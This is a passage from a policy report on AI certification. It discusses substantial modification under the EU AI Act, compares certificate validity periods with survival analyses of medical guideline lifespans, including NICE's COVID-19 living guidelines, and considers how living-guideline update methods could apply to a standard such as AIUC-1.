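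- The change affects the system's compliance with the technical requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. This exemption covers only learning systems, but providers of other systems can get a similar result, because the definition of substantial modification already leaves out planned changes.

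The provider therefore has a good deal of control over when its system needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a June paper for the think tank CERRE, treats this as a strategic choice, because the more broadly a provider defines its initial assessment, the fewer later changes will require another. A notified body can object to a plan that would allow almost any change, but when a provider assesses itself, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan before the system goes on sale.

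Schnurr applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer that buys an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. Under the Act, the retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on all of a provider's duties.

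More ordinary changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and this significantly affects accuracy.

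The word "affects" causes part of the difficulty. Read literally, it includes improvements, so a provider that made its system more accurate could need a new assessment. Schnurr recommends starting from a narrower test in the Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general handbook on EU product rules, which treats a modified product as new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The *Blue Guide* also lets manufacturers skip tests on anything the modification has not affected, which would make many reassessments cheaper. But the guide is not binding, and the Act's definition does not mention an increase in risk.

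A definition that covers one system at a time can also leave out changes in how several systems work together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second uses that estimate to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores that mean something different from the ones its provider tested it on, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has substantially modified either system.

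Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria, lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and worked examples for both engineers and lawyers. Schnurr suggests borrowing from the EU's guidance on software changes in medical devices and its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a product security law with an almost identical definition. Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally not count, because a strict reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and all three would benefit from a lenient reading. As a safeguard against such a reading, Schnurr also proposes checking periodically whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden.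 The check seems worthwhile for systems that change every few weeks, because a provider could otherwise replace most of a system in small steps without triggering an assessment. Technical tests could help to decide when a change matters, but the Act does not prescribe any.

*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, lists guidelines on substantial modification among those the Commission plans. The AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to Schnurr. On 19 May the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. In *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect the draft to influence regulators, though it is not strictly binding. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the draft covers only classification and arrived more than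 three months late. It therefore does not settle what counts as a modification. A similar delay to the guidelines on substantial modification would matter more, because providers have to decide which future changes to plan for before their first assessment.

Article 111 has a worse version of the same problem. It refers to "significant changes" in design, which the Act does not define. The definition of substantial modification is hard to apply here because it compares a change with what the provider planned in its initial assessment, and exempt systems have never had an initial assessment.

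### A system certified in 2028

Suppose a company sells stadiums a face recognition system that picks out banned visitors in a crowd, where the law allows this. The system uses an image model licensed from another developer. It goes on sale in March 2028, too late for the exemption. The company could do its own assessment because it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards, but its customers want a certificate, so it goes to a notified body. The certificate is valid for the maximum four years, until March 2032.

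In 2029 the standards bodies revise the robustness standard, adding harder tests of whether someone can fool a camera with a printed photograph. The Commission cites the new edition and leaves the old reference in force until March 2031. The certificate remains valid throughout. The notified body could use the new tests to look for a fault, and would have to act if it found one, but it does not have to look just because the standard changed. After March 2031 the company loses the presumption of conformity that came with the old edition. If an authority then questioned the system, the company would need other evidence of robustness, and a certificate based on the old tests might not be very persuasive.

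In June 2030 the company replaces the image model with a newer one. If its 2028 documentation planned for such replacements and limited how much performance could change, and the new model stays within those limits, the company can argue that the system needs no new assessment. Schnurr leaves open whether a replacement like this needs one, for the same reason. If instead the new model is better overall but misidentifies older visitors more often, and the company had not planned for that, the change affects accuracy and is very probably a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

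Since the old edition still gives a presumption of conformity in June 2030, the company can apply it again. The notified body could then issue another four-year certificate, valid until June 2034, based on tests that the Commission withdraws in March 2031. Article 44 does not require a certificate to expire when the standard behind it is withdrawn. A careful notified body would ask for the new edition or shorten the certificate. Even under the new edition, the *Blue Guide* could let the company skip tests on parts the new model did not affect. If a separate component detects printed photographs, it might never undergo the harder 2029 tests.

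If the company had kept its old model, no rule would have required a reassessment before March 2032. The Act therefore gives a provider some reason to delay an upgrade, even one that would make the system safer.

If the company had made its first sale in November 2027, it would have needed no certificate, and the standard's revision in 2029 would have had no legal effect on it. Replacing the model in 2030 would probably count as a significant change in design, which would bring the system under the high-risk rules for the first time, nearly three years after its launch. If the company had built the system for the police, it would have had to comply by 2 August 2030 even if it had kept the old model, and a public authority would have assessed the system.

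## How long medical recommendations last before they need changing

The validity periods described so far run from twelve months for AIUC-1 to five years for some systems under the EU AI Act. Whether a period is too long depends largely on how fast the requirements behind the certificate go out of date. AI certification schemes are too new to have much of a record of this. Since 2001, medical researchers have measured how fast guidelines go out of date, usually with survival analysis.

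### How survival analysis works

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a change to a recommendation. When a study ends, some recommendations have not changed yet. Statisticians call these *censored*, because the researcher knows only that they lasted at least a certain time, such as eight months.

Suppose a researcher follows five recommendations. One changes after 6 months, another after 12 and another after 18. Of the two that never change during the study, one is 8 months old when the study ends and the other is 24 months old. The usual technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, goes through the changes in order of age:

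- At 6 months, one of the five changes, so 80% survive.
- At 12 months, only three are still under observation, because the 8-month-old has dropped out of the count. One of the three changes, which leaves two-thirds of 80%, or 53%.
- At 18 months, one of the remaining two changes, which leaves half of 53%, or 27%.

The median lifespan, here 18 months, is the age at which the surviving share falls to half or less. Excluding the 8-month-old recommendation would have given a median of 12 months. Similarly, a quarter of the recommendations have changed by the lower quartile, and three quarters by the upper one.

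The method counts every event equally, so the result depends on what the researcher defines as an event. It also assumes that censored items would have changed at the same rate as the rest.

### Conventional guidelines and reviews

Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*, checked 17 guidelines from a US federal health agency. They surveyed the 170 experts who had sat on the original panels, 71% of whom replied, and searched for evidence published up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not decide about one. About 90% of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but about half were out of date after 5.8 years.

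According to AHRQ (2002), the agency that published the guidelines, the reviewers put a guideline in the worst group, those marked for withdrawal, if new evidence called even one key recommendation into question or suggested that the guideline needed a new one. They marked the guidelines on heart failure, unstable angina and cataracts for withdrawal, but neither of the two on pressure ulcers.

The figures for England are similar. Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2012), in *Survival Analysis of the Life-Span of NICE Clinical Practice Guidelines*, studied the guidelines that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes for the health service. The median lifespan was 60 months, and about 86% of guidelines were still up to date after three years. NICE's policy was to review each guideline at three years, so most of those reviews would find nothing to update. Alderson and colleagues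 suggested reviewing less often and letting stakeholders trigger an earlier review when they had concerns. Shekelle and colleagues had recommended a check every three years based on nearly the same numbers. They differ on how bad it is to leave one outdated guideline in use compared with reviewing six sound ones unnecessarily, which survival data don't measure.

Medical guidelines rest on systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the trials on a question. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures. They counted a review as needing an update if, for example, new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed a new harm. The median time before a review needed updating was 5.5 years, but 15% needed it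 within a year and 23% within two.

These studies differ in how quickly documents went out of date at different ages. At a constant rate, the same fraction of the documents still current would go out of date every month, so the share still current would halve with each median lifespan. With a 60-month median, this predicts that 34% of NICE's guidelines would be out of date at three years, but Alderson and colleagues found 14%. For the US guidelines, a constant rate predicts 35% at 3.6 years, but the actual figure was about 10%. Whole guidelines seem to go out of date slowly at first and then in greater numbers. The reviews come much closer to a constant rate, which predicts 12% after one year and 22% after two.

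In 7% of the reviews, the signal for an update had already appeared by the day of publication. When Shojania and colleagues counted from the end of the literature search instead of from publication, only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year. A certification scheme has a similar gap between gathering evidence and publishing requirements. A requirement published in July may rest on tests or attack lists that are already two years old, and a certificate issued in August starts its twelve months later still.

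Reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues (2017), in *Living systematic reviews*, cite their median lifespan of 2.9 years in arguing that developers should update recommendations one at a time. If a developer revises the whole guideline every three years, they argue, some recommendations will be wrong for part of that time, and the work on others will be wasted because their evidence has not changed.

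Akl and colleagues also cite a study from the Spanish National Health System that followed individual recommendations, which resemble requirements more closely than whole guidelines do. Of 113 recommendations from four guidelines, about 92% were still valid one year after the original literature search, 81% after three years and 78% after four. The researchers counted a recommendation as out of date once they found a study that could justify changing it, and the clinical experts and the methodologist who judged this often disagreed. The 92% is therefore rough, but it's the best available estimate of the share of ordinary medical recommendations that stay valid for a year.

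### NICE's COVID-19 living guidelines

All these guidelines were written in the conventional way, in fields where research moves at a normal speed. Guidelines for COVID-19 were written much faster. On 11 March 2020 the health service asked NICE for guidelines, and NICE published the first on 20 March. Paul Chrisp, who ran NICE's guidelines centre at the time, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that development initially took 5 to 10 days instead of 12 to 24 months (*Witness Statement of Paul Chrisp*, 2024). He said that staff shortened consultation and that patient experts did not help with drafting.

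*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) measured how long recommendations lasted in all 26 of NICE's living guidelines on COVID-19. The study followed each of the 1,182 recommendations until NICE published an update to it or withdrew it, or until 31 August 2022. An updated recommendation entered the data again as a new one. One reviewer extracted the dates and a second checked them. Most of the researchers were NICE staff, and they believe this is the first such study of living recommendations.

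Overall the median lifespan was 739 days, about two years. It varied greatly with the kind of recommendation:

| Recommendations | Number | Lower quartile (days) | Median (days) | Upper quartile (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 332 | 739 | 781 |
| How to run services | 620 | 643 | 739 | 781 |
| Patient experience | 110 | 345 | 733 | 795 |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 328 | 368 | 795 |
| Drug treatments | 205 | 161 | 335 | 775 |
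| Other treatments, such as breathing support | 80 | 354 | 775 | 775 |

Drug recommendations lasted less than half as long as other treatment recommendations. This makes sense because companies and universities ran drug trials throughout the period, and each result could overturn existing advice, while hardly anyone ran trials on questions such as how to organise a dialysis unit during a pandemic.

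The same pattern appears when the recommendations are grouped by evidence. The 1,074 based on panel consensus, with no references attached, had a median of 739 days, while the 60 based on quantitative studies had a median of 321 days. Recommendations backed by trials are usually in fields where more trials are coming, so they can need changing sooner than those based on expert opinion. In AI schemes, the comparable requirements are those that depend on measured attacks and test results. This evidence suggests they would need changing sooner than requirements about roles and policies, even though they have better support when they are written.

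McFarlane and colleagues also split the changes into major ones, which followed a new or updated evidence review, and minor ones, such as a repaired link or a clearer sentence. Recommendations that ended in a minor change had lasted a median of 100 days. For those that ended in a major change, the results section gives a median of 739 days, but the discussion section gives 781, which is the upper quartile in the results. The split doesn't help with planning, because nobody can tell at publication which kind of change a recommendation will get. It also leaves out the 228 recommendations that had not changed by the end of the study, which makes both groups look shorter-lived than they would otherwise.

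### What the 739 days measure

In McFarlane and colleagues' study, the 739 days for fast-moving recommendations is the time until NICE did something to the recommendation, including editorial fixes, so it shouldn't be taken as the time it takes for evidence to overtake one. The study counted a withdrawal, or the merging of one guideline into another, as a major change. It also counted a new evidence review, even if the recommendation's wording stayed the same.

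The reported numbers look odd. If recommendations changed at a constant rate with a median of 739 days, the lower quartile would be about 307 days, close to the reported 332, and the upper quartile would be about 1,478 days, far from the reported 781. No study of this length could have produced an upper quartile of 1,478 days, since even the oldest recommendation was only 894 days old when follow-up ended. A quarter of the recommendations changed in the 42 days between the reported median and upper quartile.

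The publication dates explain why. In May 2022 NICE withdrew a whole batch of COVID-19 guidelines together, on the ground that clinicians now managed the risk like that of other respiratory infections. Counting forward from the publication dates of some of them gives the study's own figures:

| Guideline withdrawn in May 2022 | Published | Days to 24 May 2022 | Where the same number appears in the study |
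|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis services | 20 March 2020 | 795 | Upper quartile for diagnosis and for patient experience |
| Severe asthma | 3 April 2020 | 781 | Upper quartile for all recommendations |
| Chronic kidney disease; interstitial lung disease | 15 May 2020 | 739 | Median for all recommendations |

The exact day is an inference. Most of NICE's notices give only the month, and two give 27 May. But adding three of the study's main figures to three publication dates gives the same day each time, which is very unlikely to be chance.

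The shorter medians have a similar origin. On 23 March 2021, NICE brought its scattered advice on managing the disease together in its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2021). This was 368 days after the first guidelines came out, which matches the median for diagnosis, and 354 days after 3 April 2020, which matches the median for all treatment recommendations combined. NICE explained that separate products had made guidance hard to find. Its staff also reviewed the content against newer evidence as they merged it, so some of the changes were real corrections, but the study does not separate these from changes that only moved text.

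So the 739 days mostly reflect the length of the emergency. Many recommendations ended because the situation they addressed had ended. For example, *Updated COVID-19 rapid guideline (NG170): cystic fibrosis* dropped NICE's advice to limit transplant services for people with cystic fibrosis because the measure was no longer needed. Without NICE's May 2022 clear-out, the median would probably be longer. The figure could also be too high, because the study counts advice as lasting until NICE withdrew it, even if it had stopped being useful months earlier. Even after noticing a problem, NICE took an average of 29 days to publish the update.

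McFarlane and colleagues say that their survival times are specific to COVID-19 and may not apply elsewhere, since the field began with no evidence and then quickly gained a lot of it. Their comparison of different kinds of recommendation is more useful than the overall median, though the merger and the withdrawals affected each kind differently. The figure for drug recommendations is the least distorted. Its lower quartile of 161 days falls well before the merger could have affected any of the guidelines from spring 2020, and its quartiles are fairly close to the 139 and 670 days that a constant rate predicts.

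### From a lifespan to a validity period

If requirements change at a constant rate with median lifespan *m*, the share that changes within a period *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). The calculation gives the following for validity periods like those of AIUC-1 (one year), ISO/IEC 42001 (three years) and the EU Act's Annex III certificates (four years):

| Median lifespan | Changed within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 4 years |
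|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months (NICE's conventional guidelines) | 13% | 34% | 43% |
| 739 days (all COVID-19 recommendations) | 29% | 64% | 75% |
| 335 days (COVID-19 drug recommendations) | 53% | 90% | 95% |

The top row overstates how many guidelines go out of date early on. Alderson and colleagues found only 14% out of date at three years, about what the formula predicts for the first year.

The middle row is uncertain because of the mass withdrawal. Another way to estimate the rate from the same study is to divide the roughly 954 changes by the combined total of 616,293 days that the recommendations were in force. That gives a median time to change of about 448 days, with 43% changed within a year. The two estimates would agree if the rate were constant. The survival curve directly shows only that between a quarter and a half of the recommendations had changed by the end of the first year.

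The one-year figure in the bottom row is more reliable because it hardly depends on the formula. A median of 335 days means that more than half the recommendations changed within a year, and the daily rate gives 51%. The row's three- and four-year figures are extrapolations, since every recommendation in the study was less than two and a half years old.

The formula can also be used to set a certificate's validity period. If a scheme's owner is willing to let a fifth of the requirements change during that period, it could be 19 months at the pace of conventional guidelines. It would be about 8 months at the overall COVID-19 pace and about three and a half months at the pace of drug recommendations, which is roughly one quarterly release. The one-fifth threshold is arbitrary, but the large differences between these periods come from the different rates of change. If a scheme contains both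 slow-changing and fast-changing requirements, a single validity period will be too long for some of them or unnecessarily short for the rest.

Making a certificate lapse whenever any requirement changes would be a mistake. If each of AIUC-1's 51 requirements had the 92% chance of surviving a year that the Spanish researchers found for ordinary medical advice, about four would change during a twelve-month certificate. The chance that none would change is about 1%, assuming they change independently. Almost every certificate would therefore be out of date in some respect before it expired, even at medicine's normal pace, so knowing which requirements changed and by how much is more useful than knowing whether any did.

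### AIUC-1's revisions by the same measure

If AIUC had picked the 26, 14 and 8 requirements that it changed in its January, April and July releases at random from 51 each time, about 30% of the requirements would have come through all three releases untouched. The real share could be anywhere from 6%, if AIUC never changed the same requirement twice, to 49%, if the later releases only touched requirements that had already changed in January. (The number in force before July may not have been exactly 51, which would shift these figures a little.)

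Around 70% of the requirements changed in about six months, while it took most of a year for half of the COVID-19 drug recommendations to change. But the 70% includes January's cleanup. If every future release were the size of July's, about half of the requirements would change in a year, almost the same as for the drug recommendations.

The match is mostly a coincidence, because the figures measure different things. Shekelle, Alderson and Shojania and their colleagues all asked whether a document needed an update, not whether it had received one, which can happen years later. *Updated recommendations* examined revisions of nine NICE guidelines and found a median gap of 7.2 years between versions, well past the five years it took for half of NICE's guidelines to go out of date. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found a similar delay for reviews.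 Among 15 reviews for which new trials had appeared within a year of publication, the median wait for an update was 25 months.

AIUC's figures have the opposite bias, because it publishes a release every quarter whether or not much has happened, and a team with a release due will find things to reword. In medicine, most scheduled updates change little. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier findings that only 3% to 9% of updated reviews from Cochrane, which had a policy of updating its reviews every two years, reached different results and conclusions. If a similar proportion of AIUC's changes were substantive, a vendor certified in December 2025 would have missed 48 changes by July, of which one to four mattered. But there is no particular reason to expect a similar proportion, since attackers adapt to security requirements, unlike diseases, which mostly do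 not adapt to medical reviews.

AIUC could replace this guess with a measurement. McFarlane and colleagues had to agree on definitions of major and minor changes and then sort 954 changes by hand. AIUC's standard is much smaller, and AIUC could record with each change whether a vendor that met the old text might fail the new one. After two or three years it would know the median lifespan of each kind of requirement and could use that to set its validity periods.

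## How living guidelines watch for new evidence and decide when to update

Teams that run living guidelines search for evidence on a schedule, but most searches don't change the published advice. A scheme owner such as AIUC could learn from them how to follow new evidence closely without repeatedly rewording requirements that certificate holders have only just met.

### From choosing a topic to retiring it

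Five years after Akl and colleagues argued for updating recommendations one at a time, El Mikati, Khabsa and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for the Development of Living Practice Guidelines in Health Care*, divided the life of a living guideline into initiation, maintenance and retirement, with the help of 51 people experienced in guidelines. Cheyne, Fraile Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for living guidelines*, opened a series of papers on practical experience in Australia, Britain and the United States. The fullest instructions are in the Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022). Taken together, these works describe seven steps:

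1. Choose the topics. A question qualifies if it is a high priority for decisions, the existing evidence leaves its answer uncertain, and new evidence is likely to appear.
2. Search for new studies on a schedule, which can differ from one recommendation to another.
3. Screen the results, discard the irrelevant ones and assign the rest to the questions they bear on.
4. Compare the new evidence with a trigger that the team agreed in advance.
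5. If the evidence meets the trigger, convene the panel of clinicians, methodologists and patients to reconsider the recommendation.
6. Publish the result with the date of the latest search.
7. Retire the topic from living mode when it stops meeting the criteria.

A topic should meet all three criteria in the first step. Polio vaccination matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is so strong that another trial would hardly change the advice. The evidence on many rare diseases is weak, but few trials are on the way. The Consortium advises against living methods in both cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) treats one of its own questions, whether magnesium sulphate prevents seizures in women with pre-eclampsia, as closed because a trial of over 10,000 women settled it and repeating the trial would be unethical. AIUC-1's control on how vendors store passwords is probably similar,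 since it matters but new research is unlikely to overturn it.

In El Mikati and colleagues' approach, a team updates each recommendation separately, so it can search for new evidence on a drug every week and on a rehabilitation exercise every year within the same guideline. It can also leave some recommendations static, as long as it says which ones and why. *Prioritization of clinical questions for the Australian Living Guideline* notes that, for inflammatory arthritis, this approach lets a team with little money build a guideline one recommendation at a time.

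The disadvantage is that readers can no longer tell how current a recommendation is from the guideline's publication date. El Mikati and colleagues therefore want developers to report when they last searched, what they concluded about the evidence, and what they decided about the recommendation. Without the search date, readers can't tell whether a recommendation that has stayed the same for two years was rechecked in a hundred searches or never rechecked at all. The same is true of an AIUC-1 requirement that hasn't changed in several releases.

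The Consortium also suggests numbering versions like software. A new recommendation, or a change in the strength or direction of an old one, would take a guideline from version 2.0 to 3.0, while an added study that changes no advice would make it 2.1. There is no agreed definition of a major change, but even a rough one would help certificate holders. A label such as "Q2 2026" gives the release date but doesn't show whether a vendor has to act.

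### What sets off an update

McFarlane and colleagues list four kinds of event that can lead NICE to update a living guideline:

- A directly relevant study appears and could affect existing recommendations.
- Policy or legislation changes substantially.
- A manufacturer or regulator withdraws a drug, or a UK regulator issues a significant safety update.
- Real-world data show that the disease has changed enough to alter hospitalisation or death rates significantly.

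NICE monitored more than published research for its COVID-19 guidelines. It searched for studies weekly, checked a list of ongoing trials monthly, and collected information from outside enquiries and its own committee members. Staff used a written framework to discuss each possible trigger for an update. According to NICE's *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate*, committee members and stakeholders start flagging future events to monitor, such as the results of a trial in progress, while they are still writing the guideline.

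A trigger based on new studies needs a threshold, and the Consortium describes several. A team can wait until the new studies include enough participants, for example 100, or until they would change the panel's certainty about an effect. It can also wait until the confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) moves relative to a value that matters for the decision. Another option is to agree on the smallest benefit that would justify new advice, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Fraile Navarro, Cheyne and colleagues (2023) found trade-offs in every choice of trigger and do not recommend any single one for all cases.

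Panels fix the threshold early to prevent bias. A panel that decides after reading a study whether it is important enough can admit the results it likes and postpone the others. Studies that fall short of the threshold accumulate, however. According to *Living evidence and guidelines*, advice from Australia's medical research council (NHMRC), developers can keep these studies on a surveillance list and add them when more data appear, but should tell users that they exist. The Consortium also leaves some room for judgement. Omitting a famous trial may damage a guideline's credibility even if the trial changes nothing, and a panel may sensibly wait if it knows a much larger study is about to finish.

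Frequent updating also raises the risk of false positives, because each time a team recalculates a combined result, an effect may look significant by chance. Statisticians disagree about whether to correct for this, and Cochrane's scientific committee does not recommend doing so. A certification scheme that tightened a requirement after every alarming test result would have the same problem, and false alarms would lead to stricter requirements for all its certificate holders.

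### Four programmes at work

At the height of the pandemic, Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce searched for new evidence every day, and every week it held panel meetings and updated its guidelines. *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*, a paper on its advice for pregnancy and birth, reports that the searches included preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. By 2022 the guidelines had reached version 57. When new research slowed, the Taskforce kept daily searches only for high-priority questions and searched weekly for the rest.

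McFarlane and colleagues report that NICE took an average of 29 days to publish a COVID-19 update. They count from the decision to update in their text, but from the first trigger in their results table. If the table is right, the 29 days include the time NICE spent deciding. Updates to drug recommendations took 23 days and those on patient experience took 48. Minor updates took slightly longer than major ones, 33 days against 28, probably because the major ones include whole guidelines that NICE withdrew.

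A large amount of new evidence can arrive without changing a guideline. NICE, for example, published its guideline on long COVID, the symptoms that persist after an infection, in December 2020 and began weekly searches. In 2021 staff assessed 11,405 studies. Many were of low quality and repeated known results, especially on how common the symptoms were, so for that question NICE later accepted only living reviews and the largest new studies.

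NICE also carried out a scheduled update that year. It widened the scope to include vaccines and children, held a rapid series of panel meetings, and in November published the update, based on evidence up to June. The work was expensive, and the new evidence gave little reason to change the existing recommendations.

In 2022 NICE stopped setting a fixed date for updating the guideline. Staff kept searching for new evidence, sent the panel a quarterly summary with an online survey, and planned to convene a meeting only if the answers justified one. They assessed 13,181 studies that year and found no urgent reason to update, though they summarised 184 that might matter later. The surveys had a 64% response rate, and the experts disagreed somewhat about vaccines and screening tools, but most considered the guideline current. After twelve months NICE moved the guideline to a lighter routine of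 tracking ongoing research and occasionally surveying the panel, with a fast track in case an important study appeared. NICE's own team judged the approach a success, but it did not run a full update in parallel to check whether the surveys had missed anything. However, the scheduled update a year earlier had found little, which makes a large omission less likely.

WHO had issued over 400 recommendations on maternal and newborn health and could not keep searching for new evidence on all of them. In 2017 it asked clinicians, researchers and other stakeholders to rate 177 existing questions, and 124 people replied. Staff searched a register of trials for studies that WHO's reviews had not yet included. An expert group spent two days reviewing the results and chose 36 high-priority questions, six of them new. By the end of 2018 WHO had published 25 new or updated recommendations.

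One of these was about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. In 2012 WHO had recommended it for heavy bleeding after childbirth only if the usual drugs failed or an injury was partly responsible. The expert group prioritized the question because it knew a large trial would soon report results. In April 2017 the trial, with over 20,000 women in 21 countries, showed that early treatment reduced deaths from bleeding. WHO convened an online panel in August and published new advice in October, about six months after the trial results. A whole WHO guideline in this field typically takes one to two years. Six months is much longer than NICE's 29 days, but WHO had to commission a new systematic review, which many of NICE's changes didn't need.

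### The Australian stroke study

Australia's Stroke Foundation moved its guidelines to living methods in 2018. The guidelines make nearly 300 recommendations on 88 topics, and the team searched monthly for new evidence on every topic without checking each one against the three criteria. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, asked the clinical experts who maintain the guidelines whether this was sensible. Of the 102 experts invited, 33 took part, and they supplied 57 assessments covering 44 topics.

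In 49 of the assessments (86%), the expert wanted the topic updated continually. But few of them understood "continually" to mean monthly:

| How often to search and update | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 3 | 5% |
| Every three months | 14 | 25% |
| Every six months | 13 | 23% |
| Yearly | 17 | 30% |
| When someone updates a good systematic review | 4 | 7% |
| Other, mostly after large trials | 6 | 11% |

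The experts were confident that their topics were important, and called 79% of them a priority for decisions. They were much less sure about the other criteria. In 49% of assessments they saw uncertainty in the evidence, and in 46% they expected new evidence soon. Nine topics met all three criteria according to at least one expert, which is a fifth of the topics assessed. (The 16% in the paper's abstract divides the same nine by the 57 assessments.)

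Turner and colleagues compared these opinions with the guidelines' records since 2017. The team had assessed new studies for 43 of the 44 topics and added studies to the evidence for 40. Recommendations had changed for eight topics, were being revised for six, and had stayed the same for the other 30. On spasticity, the muscle stiffness that often follows a stroke, the team assessed 104 studies and added 41 without changing a recommendation. On oral health, it assessed only ten and added five, and the recommendation changed, although one expert had thought the topic did not need continual updating.

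The three criteria were only a rough guide to which topics would change. Four of the nine topics that met all three had changed or were under revision (44%), compared with ten of the other 35 (29%). With so few topics, the difference could easily be chance. The experts also answered after most of these changes had happened, so even a strong association would not show that they could have predicted the changes.

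The survey has other weaknesses. Two thirds of the experts did not answer, and the topics left without answers were more often acute medical ones. Those who did answer also do the reviewing, so their preference for yearly updates partly reflects concern about their own workload. One wrote that for a topic with many small trials, updating "more than yearly is not worth the resources". Another favored more frequent updates for the same kind of topic because smaller batches were easier to manage.

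### Searching often and publishing seldom

The Stroke Foundation responded by separating two decisions that it had tied together. It continued to search every month but consulted the clinical experts only every six months. If a study clearly affects a recommendation, a small central team sends it to the experts immediately. (Cheyne and colleagues, in their paper on health technology assessment, say that the stroke searches are quarterly, but the stroke team's own papers say monthly.)

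Other programmes separate the two in a similar way:

| Programme | Search | Expert review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian COVID-19 guidelines at the peak | Daily | Weekly | Weekly |
| NICE's COVID-19 guidelines | Weekly | When a trigger arose | About a month after a trigger |
| NICE's long COVID guideline in 2022 | Continuous | Quarterly survey | No urgent update needed |
| Australian stroke guidelines | Monthly | Every six months, or sooner for critical studies | When a recommendation changes |
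| The Consortium's current standard | Every three months | As needed | Every six months |

Searching takes less of people's time than the later steps. A few trained staff can do it, while a panel meeting takes up the time of many clinicians, and a published change takes up the time of everyone who follows the guideline. Frequent searching is mainly useful for catching the rare urgent study. If a team searches and meets every six months, an important result can go unseen for almost half a year. With monthly searches and a fast track for urgent studies, the team sees it within a few weeks, and routine studies still accumulate for the next meeting.

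AIUC publishes twice as often as the Consortium's standard requires of a living guideline. It could search monthly, change binding requirements once or twice a year, and issue an urgent revision between releases when a trigger was met. The Consortium also tells its guideline users every three months what new evidence it has found and how it plans to respond. Similar notices would let certificate holders prepare for a requirement before it took effect. The slower schedule would be safe only if the urgent revision process worked, and a certification scheme would have to show that it did.

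### Workload, automation and money

*Towards a new model for producing evidence-based guidelines* (McDonald, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews in 2016 with 16 groups of Australian guideline developers. Under the older method, a five-year update of one guideline with nearly 300 recommendations meant screening over 100,000 abstracts, which a participant called "just too big for human beings to do". None of the groups had used software to screen studies automatically, though many were interested.

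The stroke team cut the volume of records mainly by narrowing its search. *Evidence surveillance for a living clinical guideline* (McDonald, Hill and colleagues, 2023) describes one monthly search of a single database, PubMed, limited to randomised trials and systematic reviews. The search returns about 400 records a month, which would be 24,000 over five years, and staff pass a sixth of them to the panels. The team checked this search against two other sources and found the narrow approach robust.

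In roughly its first three years, the living programme published four major updates with 34 new or revised recommendations. If the monthly volume stayed about the same, that is roughly 400 records, and 70 studies for the experts to consider, for each new or revised recommendation. This suggests how much reading a standards body should expect to do for each useful revision. The other studies were still useful because they confirmed that the existing advice was right.

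Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, surveyed the stroke guideline's developers. Of the 41 who answered the question about workload, 23 said living methods had increased it, while four said it had fallen because each update was smaller. Developers also wanted the work to be more predictable, which is difficult because it depends on what other researchers publish. Still, 83% rated the experience as good or excellent. Only about a third of the people invited took part, and those who had given up on living methods may have been less likely to reply.

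NHMRC says a living update costs far less than a traditional one, but a team has to do more of them, so the total cost depends on how many updates the triggers set off. Managing conflicts of interest also takes time. A panel member can get a new job or grant between meetings, and NICE's long COVID team often had to update its register of interests at short notice. A register last updated at the standard's launch would be a serious weakness for a scheme like AIUC-1, whose technical contributors include a certificate holder.

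Software can do part of the screening. *A practical guide to living evidence* (Allida, Hackett and colleagues, 2024) lists tools that send alerts when a saved search finds something new, remove duplicates and rank records by likely relevance. The best-measured tools are classifiers that identify records of randomised trials. The guide cites a study in which such classifiers removed 60–80% of the irrelevant records while keeping 99% of the trials. For a search that returned 10,000 records, 100 of them trials, staff would have roughly 6,000 to 8,000 fewer records to read and would miss about one trial.

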